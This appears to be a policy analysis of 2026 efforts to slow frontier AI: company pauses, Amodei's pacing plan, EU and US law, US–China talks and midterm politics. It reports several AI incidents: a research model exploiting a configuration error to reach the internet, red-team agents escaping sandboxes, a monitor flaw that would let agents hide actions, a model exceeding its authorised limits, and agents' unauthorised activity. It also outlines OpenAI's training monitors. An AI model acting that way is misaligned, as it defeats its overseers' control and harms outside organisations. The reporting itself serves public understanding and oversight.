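| US export controls (by July) | Companies had to suspend or restrict models | US officials | US officials | Anthropic restored access after several weeks |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July) | Nothing | Nobody needed to | Employees of AI companies | Dario Amodei took up its aim in September |
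| OpenAI's training pauses (August and September) | Only OpenAI's own staff | OpenAI, with a partial outside review | OpenAI | Training resumed fully on 1 October |
| European Commission's powers (from August) | Documents, safety measures, withdrawal of a model, fines | The Commission | EU lawmakers | In force |
| Promises to admit evaluators (September) | Nothing by law | Outside evaluators | Company leaders | Evaluators began work at Anthropic |
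| White House accord (29 September) | Nothing by law | Internal and outside reviewers | The president and company leaders | Amodei asked for binding rules in November |
| US–China dialogue (from September) | Nothing | Each government reports its own incidents | The two governments | A warning channel and an unwritten understanding on military AI |

### A dropped pledge and a letter

Anthropic's scaling policy sets out the safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. In an earlier version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready. In February, it dropped that pledge for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor. It could do this because it wrote the policy itself and nobody else could enforce it.

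In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. More people signed later. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow all of them together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

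The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the open letter was a request for preparation, not for a change of pace. A chief executive could therefore sign it without delaying any model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an emerging industry view that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

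### How the pauses began and ended

OpenAI slowed its development unilaterally, though briefly. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, often with real tools and network access, so a capable model can do harm before its release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it tried smaller ones, and restarted it on 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that month.

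OpenAI used the time to cut risky programs off from the internet and to monitor more of its training. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and it acknowledged that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI alone decided what to pause and when it was safe to continue, though it wrote that it intended to involve outside organisations.

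On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access.

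Three weeks later, two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several more weaknesses that OpenAI had missed, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluators had no part in deciding when training should restart.

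In late September, OpenAI also reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Withholding a release protects the public from misuse of the product, but the company can still use the model to build the next one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk expects research to continue at its present speed while companies keep new capabilities to themselves. Withholding releases would do little to prevent the kind of incident that caused the pauses, because those agents were still in training or testing. It would also leave voters and most officials judging the pace of AI by products that lag further and further behind what companies have.

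### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he changed his mind about slowing AI development. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer networks, so researchers can study these faults directly. He thinks an extra year or two of such work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

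His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to take the first step. The second step needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. In short replies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay pointed to the right path, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

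By November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But those regulators can fine a bank or restrict its business, whereas an evaluator who sees a dangerous training run can only object or report it.

Amodei seems to accept that promises are not enough. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In September, Amodei still wanted companies to set voluntary standards while lawmakers caught up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier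 as a whole. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

He also defends his company's strategy of leading the industry so that its safety practices spread to competitors. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become more interested in it. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's main objection, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices. He considers this a bad trade if even the best practices in the industry fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

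### What governments could compel

The US government had already shown that it could stop a product. By the time of the July letter, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because officials found it had similar capabilities. No voluntary measure in 2026 affected the timetables of both a company and its rival as directly. But these controls limited who could use a finished model and did not stop the companies from training the next one.

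The European Commission has had wider powers since August. It can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model, and require the company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion. Because the law mainly covers models that companies offer in the EU, the Commission has less power over a model that a Californian company uses only internally.

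California, Illinois and New York have also passed laws on frontier AI developers. California requires the largest companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Disclosure can reveal a danger early enough for someone to act, but it doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI.

President Trump preferred an agreement without legal force. He and the companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. Under it, the companies are to carry out internal and external reviews of their technology, according to NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026). Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. A company that broke the accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no court could punish it. Trump wrote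 earlier that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, so a company's duties under the accord may depend largely on what he wants at the time.

Members of Congress offered stronger measures, which Common Dreams compares:

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require transparency, independent evaluation and prompt reports of serious incidents |
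| Duty-of-care bill | Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Make developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes, and let the government block unsafe models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new agency has set safety rules |

Under the third bill, a company that broke the ban could be forced to close, and its developers could spend 20 years in prison. More than a hundred Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the autumn recess so members could work on AI. He sent members home to campaign, which made legislation unlikely before the new Congress met in January 2027.

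France also convened a session of the United Nations Security Council on the subject in September, and Altman and Amodei briefed its members. The Council can adopt resolutions that bind every member state, but the United States and China, the two countries racing to develop AI, could each veto any limit on it.

### Washington and Beijing

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The next exchange is due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

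On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik carried remarks by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent said the dialogue was under way and the two countries were setting up the warning channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not conduct major military actions by itself. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military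 SI*, no written statement after the talks included the understanding on military decisions.

It also doesn't specify what counts as taking part, and an officer with ten seconds to approve a target can't really judge the machine's choice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

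The warning channel is more practical. If an escaped American agent attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an act of war, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. Both governments benefit from this even if they continue to race, so reporting an accident doesn't show that either is willing to slow down. The channel therefore does little to help them slow down together. Trump also told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that people have to be careful with it.

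### After the midterm elections

On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. They can now investigate the administration, bargain over spending, pass bills and block the president's nominees (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Trump can still veto legislation (Revell 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each house, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) thought the Democrats might end up with as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. A law that the president opposes would therefore need a good number of Republican votes.

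Hashim nevertheless expects a bill on frontier models to pass early in 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it. The journalist Casey Newton is less hopeful, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). After 2016, Congress argued about social media for years without passing meaningful regulation, and left most of the work to judges and juries. AI develops much faster than social media did, so the same delay would matter more.

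Hashim thinks AI decided few votes in the midterm election outside some local contests. Newton lists high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption among the reasons voters turned against Republicans. Voters did approve limits on data centres in at least 38 places, but the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of these measures were in Ohio and that some only regulate zoning or require approval for new buildings.

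Even so, local limits could slow AI more than the White House accord does. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Voters who reject a data centre are deciding what to allow near their homes, and they may have no opinion about superintelligence. Companies can also build elsewhere. Cato mentions Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

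Two funding groups with opposing aims for AI regulation spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which Anthropic helps fund and which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and both groups' results reflect how they picked candidates more than what voters wanted. The new House will include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado.

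### Wang's warning

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving". A mathematician at Anthropic had just announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 160 years old. Wang argued that AI research is much less demanding than such a proof, so models will probably soon automate it. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as rejecting a "handover" of society to AI and calling it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable.

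Wang wrote that the whole industry would have to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on it. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had neither offered to slow Meta down nor asked the government to do it. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates an agreement with China. Common Dreams also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to act before 2027. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and instead fears the people who control the software.

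Wang replied the next day in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and had signed the accord. He added that Mark Zuckerberg had asked all AI companies, including Meta, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself.

Of everything Wang mentioned, Zuckerberg's request comes closest to a speed limit, but it limits the share of computing power a company uses for self-improvement, not the amount. If a company kept that share at 10% and doubled its computing power every year, the amount it used for self-improvement would also double every year. Inspectors would also struggle to tell self-improvement from serving customers, since a company can sell a coding agent and have the same agent write the code for its successor.

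### Restraint, self-interest and rivals

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's worry may be genuine but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader well. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions a blunter suspicion, that the essay was marketing for the share sale.

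Self-interest could explain much of what the companies did. OpenAI has informed more than a hundred organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position would repair its systems even if it cared only about lawsuits and lost customers. Its two pauses lasted about 25 days in total and ended when OpenAI was satisfied with the repairs, whereas Amodei wants an extra year or two. The political donations also fit this explanation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. Brockman also helps to fund Leading the Future. He may sincerely believe that light regulation is best, but he funded opposition to candidates who wanted to make restraint compulsory.

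A selfish motive is a harder explanation for Anthropic's decision, just before a share sale, to invite in outsiders who could report embarrassing incidents, because this could frighten investors as well as reassure them. A pause can also be useful even if the motive is selfish. Fear of lawsuits, for example, leads companies to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. But that fear works badly for a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it, which is a good reason for regulation.

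The idea that companies hold back only as long as their rivals do fits Anthropic's February revision and the July letter best. It also fits Altman's remark that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which leaves open what Chinese pressure might justify. But OpenAI paused in August even though its rivals hadn't promised to do the same, so a company will apparently accept a few weeks' delay on its own after a serious incident. Nobody has yet seen one accept a delay of many months while a competitor caught up, and the companies' statements give little reason to expect it.

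### Losing the lead and delaying the benefits

Many people object that if American companies slow down, China will build superintelligence first. This is a weak objection to the pauses that actually took place. If Chinese companies were six months behind, for example, 25 days would use up about a seventh of the lead, and OpenAI's American competitors kept working for most of those days. The objection is much stronger against a slowdown of a year or two, which could easily last longer than the lead.

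The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei would protect the lead by keeping the chip restrictions that Beijing resents and by preventing the theft of models. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Bessent confirmed after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety non-profit, argues, however, that an existential risk threatens China too and that it would be premature to give up on an agreement. Xi's remarks about human control give this view some support, though they did not commit him to anything.

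Slowing down could also cause deaths by delaying cures. Amodei takes this seriously because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If a one-year slowdown delayed cures that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, about 6 million more people would die. Counting only people now alive, the slowdown would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points.

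The actual harm from a year's delay would probably be lower, because doctors and scientists could keep using the models they already have, and many treatments would have to wait for clinical trials anyway. Whether the delay would reduce the risk depends on what researchers did with the year. Someone who believes, as Amodei did in 2023, that they would learn nothing useful has no reason to accept any delay.
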